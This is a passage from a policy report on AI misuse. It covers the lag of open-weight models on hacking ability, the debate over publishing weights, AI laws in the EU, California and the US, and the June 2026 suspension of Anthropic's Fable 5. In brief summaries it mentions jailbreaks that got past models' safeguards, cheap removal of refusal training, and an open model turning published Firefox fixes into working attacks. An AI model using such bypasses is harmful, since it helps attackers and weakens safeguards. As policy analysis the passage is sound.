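Criminals can also run a model themselves. RUSI estimates that suitable hardware for a leading open model released in July 2026 costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. That would be too expensive for a lone fraudster but not for a successful ransomware gang. Most criminals wouldn't need their own hardware, since a hosting provider spreads the cost over many customers.

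RUSI noted in September that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. This is weaker evidence that open models are safe than it seems, because developers of closed models monitor their customers and publish what they find, while nobody monitors a copy of an open model running in a criminal's own data centre.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models are only months behind closed ones, so restricting the best closed models would keep their abilities from most attackers for only about that long.

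*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure depends partly on when someone measures it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

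Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, has its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's data, give estimates for hacking alone.

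| Source | What it measures | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October | 6–7 months |

Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. AISI had measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed. Barry's later figure is slightly higher, but it doesn't show that the gap widened again, because AISI and Barry used different tests.

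Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Barry's estimate. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security, and concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. But Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for vetted defenders in June, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that hacked about as well on these tests.

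All of these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can use or test. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

### What the lag buys

Because open models lag the best closed models by a few months, defenders can see roughly what any attacker will soon be able to do and use the closed models to look for flaws first. But they benefit only if they find a flaw, fix it and get users to install the fix before an open model catches up.

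Suppose finding a flaw takes 30 days, repairing it takes 70, as it did for PHP, and getting the update installed by most users takes another 60. (The first and last figures are invented.) The whole process takes 160 days. If the lag is 190 days, defenders finish 30 days early, but if it is 120 days, most users are exposed for 40 days. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

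Vetted access gives defenders a longer head start. Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in April, almost seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The actual head start may have been shorter, since AISI compared Kimi with the newer Mythos 5, and an earlier open model may already have matched the preview.

For some attacks, it hardly matters that open models lag behind private ones. Firefox's developers publish repaired code before all users receive the update, so an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how the open model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. Keeping a stronger model private would not have prevented this, because the published repair gave the weaker model enough information to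 build the attack. Getting updates to users faster would help more.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes further, arguing that open models have made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. Uren thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. That is probably right in the long run, but "moot" is too strong, because five months is a long time for a software company that uses it well, even if it makes little difference to a hospital that takes a year to install updates.

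### The dispute over openness

The first argument for open weights is that they let outsiders study much more thoroughly how a model works internally or responds to further training. AISI, which spends much of its time on the dangers, accepts that open models help with some kinds of safety research and make collaboration easier.

Open models also help defenders. A power company can use one to search its own code for flaws without sending the code to a foreign supplier, and no outside filter will block its engineers' requests as suspected attacks. Vetted access doesn't fully replace open models, because a small charity or a volunteer who maintains a popular program may never get approved.

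Mozilla, which makes Firefox, emphasises ownership. It describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. The broadcaster's licence leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has published its model's weights, training data and code. Mozilla also lists an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Without such competitors, a few companies could charge more and decide who gets to use the technology.

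The suspension of Fable 5 strengthens this argument. The ability to withdraw a model is a safeguard if the model turns out to be dangerous, but it also lets one government cut off customers in other countries. Anyone who had built a hospital system or a national tax service on Fable 5 would have had good reason to want their own copy.

Many of the most appealing examples, though, involve small, specialised models. A model that recognises diseased leaves can't break into a company's network, so its success doesn't help much in deciding whether a developer should publish the weights of a leading hacking model. The arguments about defence, price and independence do apply to the strongest models, and are harder to answer.

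The main argument for restriction is that publication can't be undone, whereas a developer who delays can still publish later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model would bring the public $100 million in benefits a month and has a 5% chance of enabling misuse that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 million. If three more months of testing would certainly reveal the danger, they are worth the $300 million in lost benefits. If the tests have only a 50% chance of revealing it, they save $250 million on average, which is less than the delay costs.

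Withholding a model also prevents very little if a comparable open model already exists. The developer should therefore compare its model with what attackers can already download, rather than with a world without AI. This favours caution mainly for the first open model to reach a dangerous level. That developer's decision is important because later developers can excuse their own releases by pointing out, correctly, that the damage has already been done.

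Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they build and how they test them. He also hopes that responsible companies will pull others along, because job candidates and customers reward good practice. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in this view because it sells access to centrally hosted models and competes with open ones. The argument also doesn't cover published weights, because careful developers can influence their rivals but can't add safeguards to weights that someone else has already released.

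The large number of software flaws reported in October 2026, including PHP2Shell, made some supporters of openness reconsider their position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But Lambert's best guess was that it had also brought more people and money into repairing the internet, and that the strain on emergency response teams seemed to be a sign that the system was working. It is too early to know whether this guess is right. The PHP flaws are weak evidence against open models, since security researchers found and reported them with the help of closed ones.

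The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in hacking. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, so delaying release by a few months has obvious value. The same delay would achieve much less against an unknown germ, because nobody can make a population immune that quickly. Dangerous biological abilities might therefore have to stay out of open models for many years.

Filtering training data may let developers release models openly with less risk. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a model's training data before training. The model lost little general ability and resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and the models were small, so filtering is far from a complete answer. But it is one of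 the few safeguards that a developer can publish along with the weights. It suits biology better than hacking, because writing good software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

### Investigating crimes that use open models

Since nobody can recall published weights, governments also need ways to catch the people who misuse them. RUSI proposes that Britain clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals routinely use such models. It wants the police, policymakers and researchers to have guidance, working relationships and technical capabilities in place by then.

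The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is the main British law on when the authorities may intercept communications, obtain records of them, or hack into devices. When a suspect uses a closed model, investigators know which company to approach, because the developer runs the service and holds the suspect's account. With an open model, the evidence may be with a company that hosts the model but didn't develop it, or on chips that the host rents from another company. It isn't obvious which of these businesses count as telecommunications operators under the Act. If the suspect runs the model at home, investigators may have to seize or hack the computer.

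Clear rules could save time in an investigation, which matters if a host deletes its records after a few days. But they wouldn't help if a host never kept records, and a host abroad may ignore a British warrant. They would also affect many innocent people, since privacy is one of the main reasons to choose an open model. Parliament would have to decide how serious a suspected crime must be before the police can read someone's conversations with an AI system, preferably before a major attack.

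## Which of the proposals are now law or government policy?

Several ideas that Brundage and colleagues raised for study in 2018 are now law, mostly in the European Union and California. In both places, developers of the most powerful models must assess some misuse risks and report serious incidents. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw a model. Monitoring of computing hardware has advanced least, and few rules affect a model once people have downloaded it.

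### What the 2018 report raised for governments

Brundage and colleagues put most of their ideas for governments in an appendix, as questions. Hacking laws punish people who break into computers, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to confuse a self-driving car, or slips misleading examples into a public data set, may never break into anything. Brundage and colleagues asked whether these people should face the same penalties as hackers. They also asked whether governments should require privacy-protecting methods of machine learning, and whether international agreements could encourage cooperation on AI security.

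The report's idea of monitoring hardware came from arms control. Inspectors track fissile material and chemical plants because weapons makers need them. AI developers need chips, so a public or semi-public database of the world's computing power might show who had the means to attack and defend. Governments would also need such a database if they later wanted to limit how people used the hardware. But chips have far more ordinary uses than plutonium. The report also raised the question of whether to count video-game consoles, which held a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI.

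The report also recommended research on spreading AI-based defences widely. For example, AI might rewrite existing software so that each part of a program could access only the data it needed.

### Rules for developers

Most laws on powerful AI models apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, counted in operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). The table compares the main laws with the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States.

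| Measure | Who it covers | Misuse risks it names | What developers must report | Maximum penalty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally above 10^25 operations | In the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation | Serious incidents, and any model that reaches the threshold | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act is, the code isn't |
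| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting largely alone | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Much the same | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
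| UK testing by AISI | Developers that cooperate | Chosen by AISI, including hacking and biological weapons | Nothing | None | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that take part | Hacking | Nothing | None | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | None in the published deadlines | Nothing to the public | None | No |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can fine developers from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but the proposal didn't change the dates for general-purpose models.

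In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by red teaming (having people attack the model), and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft. Red teaming is the one practice that the 2018 report plainly told developers to adopt, and it is now a legal duty, at least for the largest models.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other companies have to show it another way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death. They should also protect their models from insiders and from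 outside attackers who don't work for a government. Protection from foreign intelligence services depends more on which attackers the developer expects, so the code is less definite about rogue states than about criminals.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations excludes nearly every university and small company. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need 29 days to reach the EU's threshold and 290 days to reach California's. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $14 million for the EU's threshold and $139 million for California's.

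But these thresholds are based on the computing used to train a model rather than the harm it can do. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. The Commission can address this by designating a model below the threshold. People who modify someone else's model are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing a model's refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

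California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Most phishing, voice fraud and ransomware is far below that level. The law's hacking clause also covers only attacks that an AI system carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". The suspected Russian group that Anthropic described in September 2026 chose its own targets and refined its agents' instructions. A much bigger attack run in the same way might fall outside the clause, depending on what the courts consider meaningful.

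The law makes some company promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. It can weaken the plan, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge about stopping training, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger, even if the company has done nothing illegal. This partly meets a 2024 demand by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the protection doesn't cover most of a company's engineers.

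For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. If releasing a model a month early brought in a hypothetical extra $50 million, the California fine alone would do little to deter this. The risk of lawsuits and bad publicity may matter more.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to make it resemble California's law. The Act also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

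Congress could override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the White House later proposed a single national standard. That proposal had not been enacted as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy.

Britain has no comparable law. In July 2024 its government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has relied on cooperation instead. AISI, which is part of the science and technology department, has to persuade companies to share their models and can't stop a release. It has still produced some of the best public evidence on what AI can do for attackers, but its lack of legal powers would become a problem if a company with a dangerous model declined to take part.

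Many countries have built institutions faster than they have developed ways to check on companies. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical testing, verification and accountability.

### The voluntary American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence for developing or publishing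 a model.

The classified test measures only hacking ability. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under separate agreements with developers, so it can still examine other risks, but the order doesn't guarantee that it will.

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that it was complete. But the White House kept the text private, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

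Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still secret on 13 October, which left outsiders unsure which models it covers and who is allowed to read it. Conner also raises the possibility that companies in the framework can't share models with other governments. That would be a serious problem for Britain's AISI. But in December AISI reported on OpenAI models after switching off their safeguards, which presumably required OpenAI's help, so sharing has evidently not stopped altogether.

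Some critics think the framework is not voluntary in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, made the same argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), citing the suspension of Fable 5 and limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

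An analysis of the order on the legal website Just Security concludes instead that the administration couldn't lawfully require licences without a statute to support it, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Both views can be right, because the government may have no general power to license models, yet a company that refuses a request might still worry about what officials could do with their other powers. Officials used one of those powers ten days after the president signed the order.

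*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government test for identifying when a model has become dangerous the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system. That seems right, since a legislature can hardly ban the release of dangerous models until someone can identify them. But companies aren't allowed to see the threshold, so they can't plan around it.

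The accord that the president and six companies signed on 29 September is broader and vaguer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary pledges on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, did not sign.

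The pledges had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House has now published. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

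These deadlines are more specific than anything in the 2018 recommendations. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who starts work in the summer. The companies also set their own minimum standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would matter more than adding deadlines.

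### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from accessing that model and the less restricted Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

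The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) gives a detailed account. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the order. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

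On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

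The government acted quickly, but there was little public evidence to justify its action. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so if a successful jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown, the government could shut down any leading model. To justify acting in this case, it would need to show that this jailbreak gave criminals something they couldn't get elsewhere, but it never publicly explained why it believed that.

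The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria and restrict a model only after CAISI makes a written finding. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened this shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would probably have helped more, because Anthropic could have challenged it. In a real emergency, it might also delay officials by some hours, which seems reasonable before suspending a product used around the world.

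### Chips and exports

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 was the closest the United States came to the 2018 idea of counting hardware. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters, including their locations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Epoch AI, a private research group, now publishes estimates of the largest AI data centres, but it can't compel anyone to disclose information.

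Governments control chips mainly to hold back rival countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. To follow the rule, the businesses involved need to know who is using the chips. This produces some of the information sought in the 2018 report, but it doesn't go into a public database.

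The rule does little to stop criminals directly. RUSI estimated that hardware for a leading open model costs about £250,000, which buys far too few chips to notice among the millions in use. The rule could affect criminals indirectly, because China makes the best open models. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. Defenders would then have longer to repair flaws before attackers could download a comparable model, but legitimate users of Kimi would also wait longer for new versions.

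On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and other open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect. The controls would hardly affect a foreign criminal who wants an existing Chinese open model.

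### Privacy, bots and ordinary software

Some proposals have fared better in laws that have little to do with frontier models. One example is security for household gadgets, which buyers have little reason to pay for. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices since April 2024. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act's main security requirements start in December 2027. These laws deal with the incentive problem better than any appeal to responsibility could, because every manufacturer in the same market has to bear the cost.

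Some places also require bots to identify themselves. A narrow California law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The AI Act is broader. From August 2026, it requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Honest companies will probably comply, but a foreign propaganda agency won't, and it can be very hard to find out who runs an account.

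The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect three months after the report came out. It requires organisations to build data protection into their systems but doesn't prescribe particular techniques. A US rule that took effect in April 2025 is closer to the report's technical proposals. It restricts transfers of large amounts of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and a few other countries, and its security requirements list differential privacy as one possible protection.

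The EU also bans some of the surveillance that the report warned about. Police there must not predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personality or characteristics. This ban might not have protected Avinash in the 2018 scenario, because the system also had data showing that he had bought smoke bombs. The Act also exempts national security and does not govern how governments outside the EU treat their own citizens.

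On liability, a revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and the maker remains liable even if a hacker exploited the defect. It is less clear whether a model is defective when it works as designed and a fraudster uses it to write convincing letters.

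American law on the criminals themselves has changed less. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. The order creates no new offence and doesn't settle whether putting a misleading sticker on a road sign counts as hacking.

The same order comes close to the 2018 proposal for public use of AI in defence. It directs the Treasury and the security agencies to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry, which would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. Other officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The 2018 report predicted that these kinds of defenders would be left behind. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial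 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with the defence of military and other government networks, which fits the report's prediction that governments would protect themselves first.

The order provides no new money. Officials are to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, but the PHP case suggests that repairs are the bigger bottleneck. A clearinghouse would be much more useful if it paid engineers to write and test repairs, because only passing on more reports could make things worse for volunteers.

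### Do these rules protect large companies?

Amodei proposed a much stricter American law in November 2026, which would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that established companies want rules they can easily afford so that smaller competitors can't keep up.

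The economics behind this are sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Rules can also favour one kind of product. A law that made developers responsible for everything people did with their models would favour companies that sell access to models they host, such as Anthropic, over developers of open models.

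Supporters of these laws reply that the thresholds exempt small companies. In California, a company with $50 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety plan, and the developer duties don't apply to it if its models stay below 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so it could apply to a start-up that spends heavily on one large model. Even for that start-up, testing should cost much less than training.

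The industry's split over these laws doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture either. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law, while Anthropic endorsed California's. If these laws clearly protected the leading companies, one would expect those companies and their backers to agree on them. But companies can misjudge their interests, and some may oppose any state law because they fear fifty different ones.

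The charge is weak against the laws in California and New York, which mostly require large companies to publish plans and report incidents. It is stronger against the federal framework, under which officials and developers jointly choose who gets early access to a powerful model, using unpublished criteria. Anthropic settled the Fable 5 dispute in private negotiations, and the next company has no published terms to rely on. A large developer can afford lawyers and a Washington office, but a start-up could lose its only product for three weeks. Publishing the criteria would reduce that advantage without giving up any testing.

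### The proposals and the closest measures

The table matches the main ideas of the 2018 report with the closest law or policy as of December 2026. The report didn't necessarily lead to these measures, since many other people were making similar proposals.

| Idea in the 2018 report | Closest measure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers working with technical researchers | AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States | Neither can demand a model or stop its release |
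| Red teaming | Required by the EU AI Act | Covers only models with systemic risk |
| Confidential reporting of flaws | EU Cyber Resilience Act; US clearinghouse | Made for ordinary software, with no common procedure for jailbreaks |
| Risk assessment before publication | EU and California duties; voluntary US review | Applies to large models, not to research papers |
| Sharing only with trusted organisations | Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 | Secret criteria |
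| Protection for whistleblowers | California's frontier AI law | Leaves out most engineers |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | US chip rule of November 2026 | No public database, and criminals need too few chips to be noticed |
| Liability for misuse | EU product liability directive | Unclear when a model works as designed |
| A duty on bots to identify themselves | EU AI Act; California's 2018 law | Hard to enforce against foreign propagandists |
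| Privacy-protecting machine learning | EU data protection law; US rule on bulk data | Little obligation to use particular techniques |
| A wider legal definition of hacking | Priority for prosecuting AI-enabled hacking in the United States | The definition itself is unchanged |
| Public use of AI for defence | US clearinghouse, and help for hospitals, banks and utilities | No new money |
| Security rules where buyers lack an incentive | British and EU laws on connected devices | The main EU requirements start in December 2027 |

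## How did policymakers and commentators respond?

Most of the press coverage of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018 focused on its frightening scenarios, and some of it misreported the recommendations. That spring a House of Lords committee examined many of the same dangers and made a firmer proposal than the report had, but the British government left the matter to existing procedures. One security specialist complained that the report exaggerated the near-term danger from hacking, and for the first five years he was roughly right. By 2026 senior officials were giving warnings similar to the report's, prompted by newer AI models rather than by the report itself.

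### Press coverage

The Reuters story, by Eric Auchard, opens with automated hacking, driverless car crashes and drones turned into weapons, and names rogue states, criminals and "lone-wolf attackers" as the likely culprits. It also wrongly lists "regulating AI as a dual-use military/commercial technology" among the recommendations. Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to take dual use seriously, but they raised new laws only as a subject for study. The mistake matters because governments usually regulate dual-use technology through export controls, and the report had advised caution about those.

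The mistake spread to other outlets. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018), which credits Reuters and the French agency AFP, repeats the line about regulation and gives the same wrong number of authors, 25 instead of 26. It leaves out Auchard's mention of the call for policymakers and technical experts to work together. That left only regulation and possible limits on publishing research, so DW's readers would have thought the authors favoured control much more than they did.

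The report recommends that researchers contact "relevant actors" when they foresee a harmful use, but Verdict, a business and technology website, changed this to "the relevant authorities". A researcher following Verdict's version would probably contact the police or a regulator rather than, say, a bank.

The table compares six accounts. Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* is one of the few that list all four recommendations.

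| Account | Who or what it warns of | What it reports of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Auchard | Rogue states, criminals, lone-wolf attackers | Cooperation between policymakers and experts, plus regulation that the report did not recommend |
| DW | The same | Only the regulation, and a question about limits on publishing |
| Verdict | Terrorists, cyber criminals, rogue states | Cooperation and researchers' responsibility, but not borrowed best practice or wider participation |
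| Gizmodo | Rival states, criminals, terrorists | All four, plus a fifth |
| World Economic Forum | Rogue states, terrorists, criminals | All four |
| Silicon Republic | State surveillance, automated warfare | All four |

The headlines about criminals and terrorists fit the report fairly well. In one of its scenarios, organised criminals launch ransomware, and its exploding cleaning robot illustrates "terrorist repurposing" of commercial AI. "Rogue states" is less apt. Verdict's example is a rogue state that hacks into a security service to leak secrets or spread disinformation, whereas the report is more concerned with authoritarian governments that watch and manipulate their own citizens. Silicon Republic's headline is right about surveillance. "Automated warfare" is more misleading, since the report explicitly excludes wars that escalate out of control because autonomous weapons act too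 fast.

Some coverage also made the forecast sound more certain or more precise than it was. Summerfield wrote in the trade magazine Financier Worldwide that, according to the report, the risk from rogue states, criminals and terrorists would "grow exponentially". The report describes exponential growth in computing power, but it doesn't estimate how fast the risk will grow.

Journalists shared responsibility for the emphasis with the University of Cambridge, whose announcement had supplied the list of rogue states, criminals and terrorists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, said in a statement that the world "could become fraught with day-to-day hazards from the misuse of AI". The recommendations were also so general that they were less newsworthy than the robot assassin scenario.

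Brundage told Reuters that the authors had "ended up with a lot more questions than answers". DW wrote that they "had to admit" this, as if it were embarrassing, although they had described the report as exploratory.

At least one organisation took up the recommendations directly. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of AI at a World Economic Forum centre in San Francisco, said her team had helped design a project to teach students about ethical AI design. The team was also working with governments and company boards on good practice for commissioning AI. The teaching project fits the report's advice on education, but the announcement doesn't include the number of students it would reach or a way to measure whether it worked.

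### The House of Lords

The House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018, eight weeks after the Cambridge announcement. It had held a nine-month inquiry and received about 225 written submissions. Its section on criminal misuse doesn't cite the Cambridge report, though both cover spear phishing, inputs that fool AI systems, and the sabotage of training data. Timing may explain this, since the committee had ordered its own report to be printed by 13 March.

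The two reports still drew on some of the same people and institutions. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where seven of the 2018 authors worked, told the committee how AI could automate spear phishing. On a visit to Cambridge, the committee met researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, to which Ó hÉigeartaigh also belonged. The researchers said people working on AI could be naive about how others might use their work, and suggested that about 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished.

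This idea went further than Brundage and colleagues, who only asked whether researchers should withhold some findings. To find the dangerous one per cent of papers, somebody would have to screen a much larger number. The committee put the idea to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. Briers agreed that researchers had a duty to prevent obvious misuse, but preferred guidelines to firm rules. He compared AI to 3D printing, which can produce illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin, a security specialist at Imperial College, took the same view and pointed to the rewards that software companies pay for privately reported flaws.

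The committee did not adopt the 1% proposal. Instead, it recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless applicants explained how others might misuse it and what they would do to prevent that. This recommendation is more concrete than anything in the 2018 recommendations because it specifies who should act and what happens to researchers who don't comply. It also applies before the work starts, unlike the impact statements that NeurIPS required two years later.

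However, companies that pay for their own research don't apply for grants, so the proposed condition would not have affected OpenAI's GPT-2 or the commercial models that followed it.

### The government's reply

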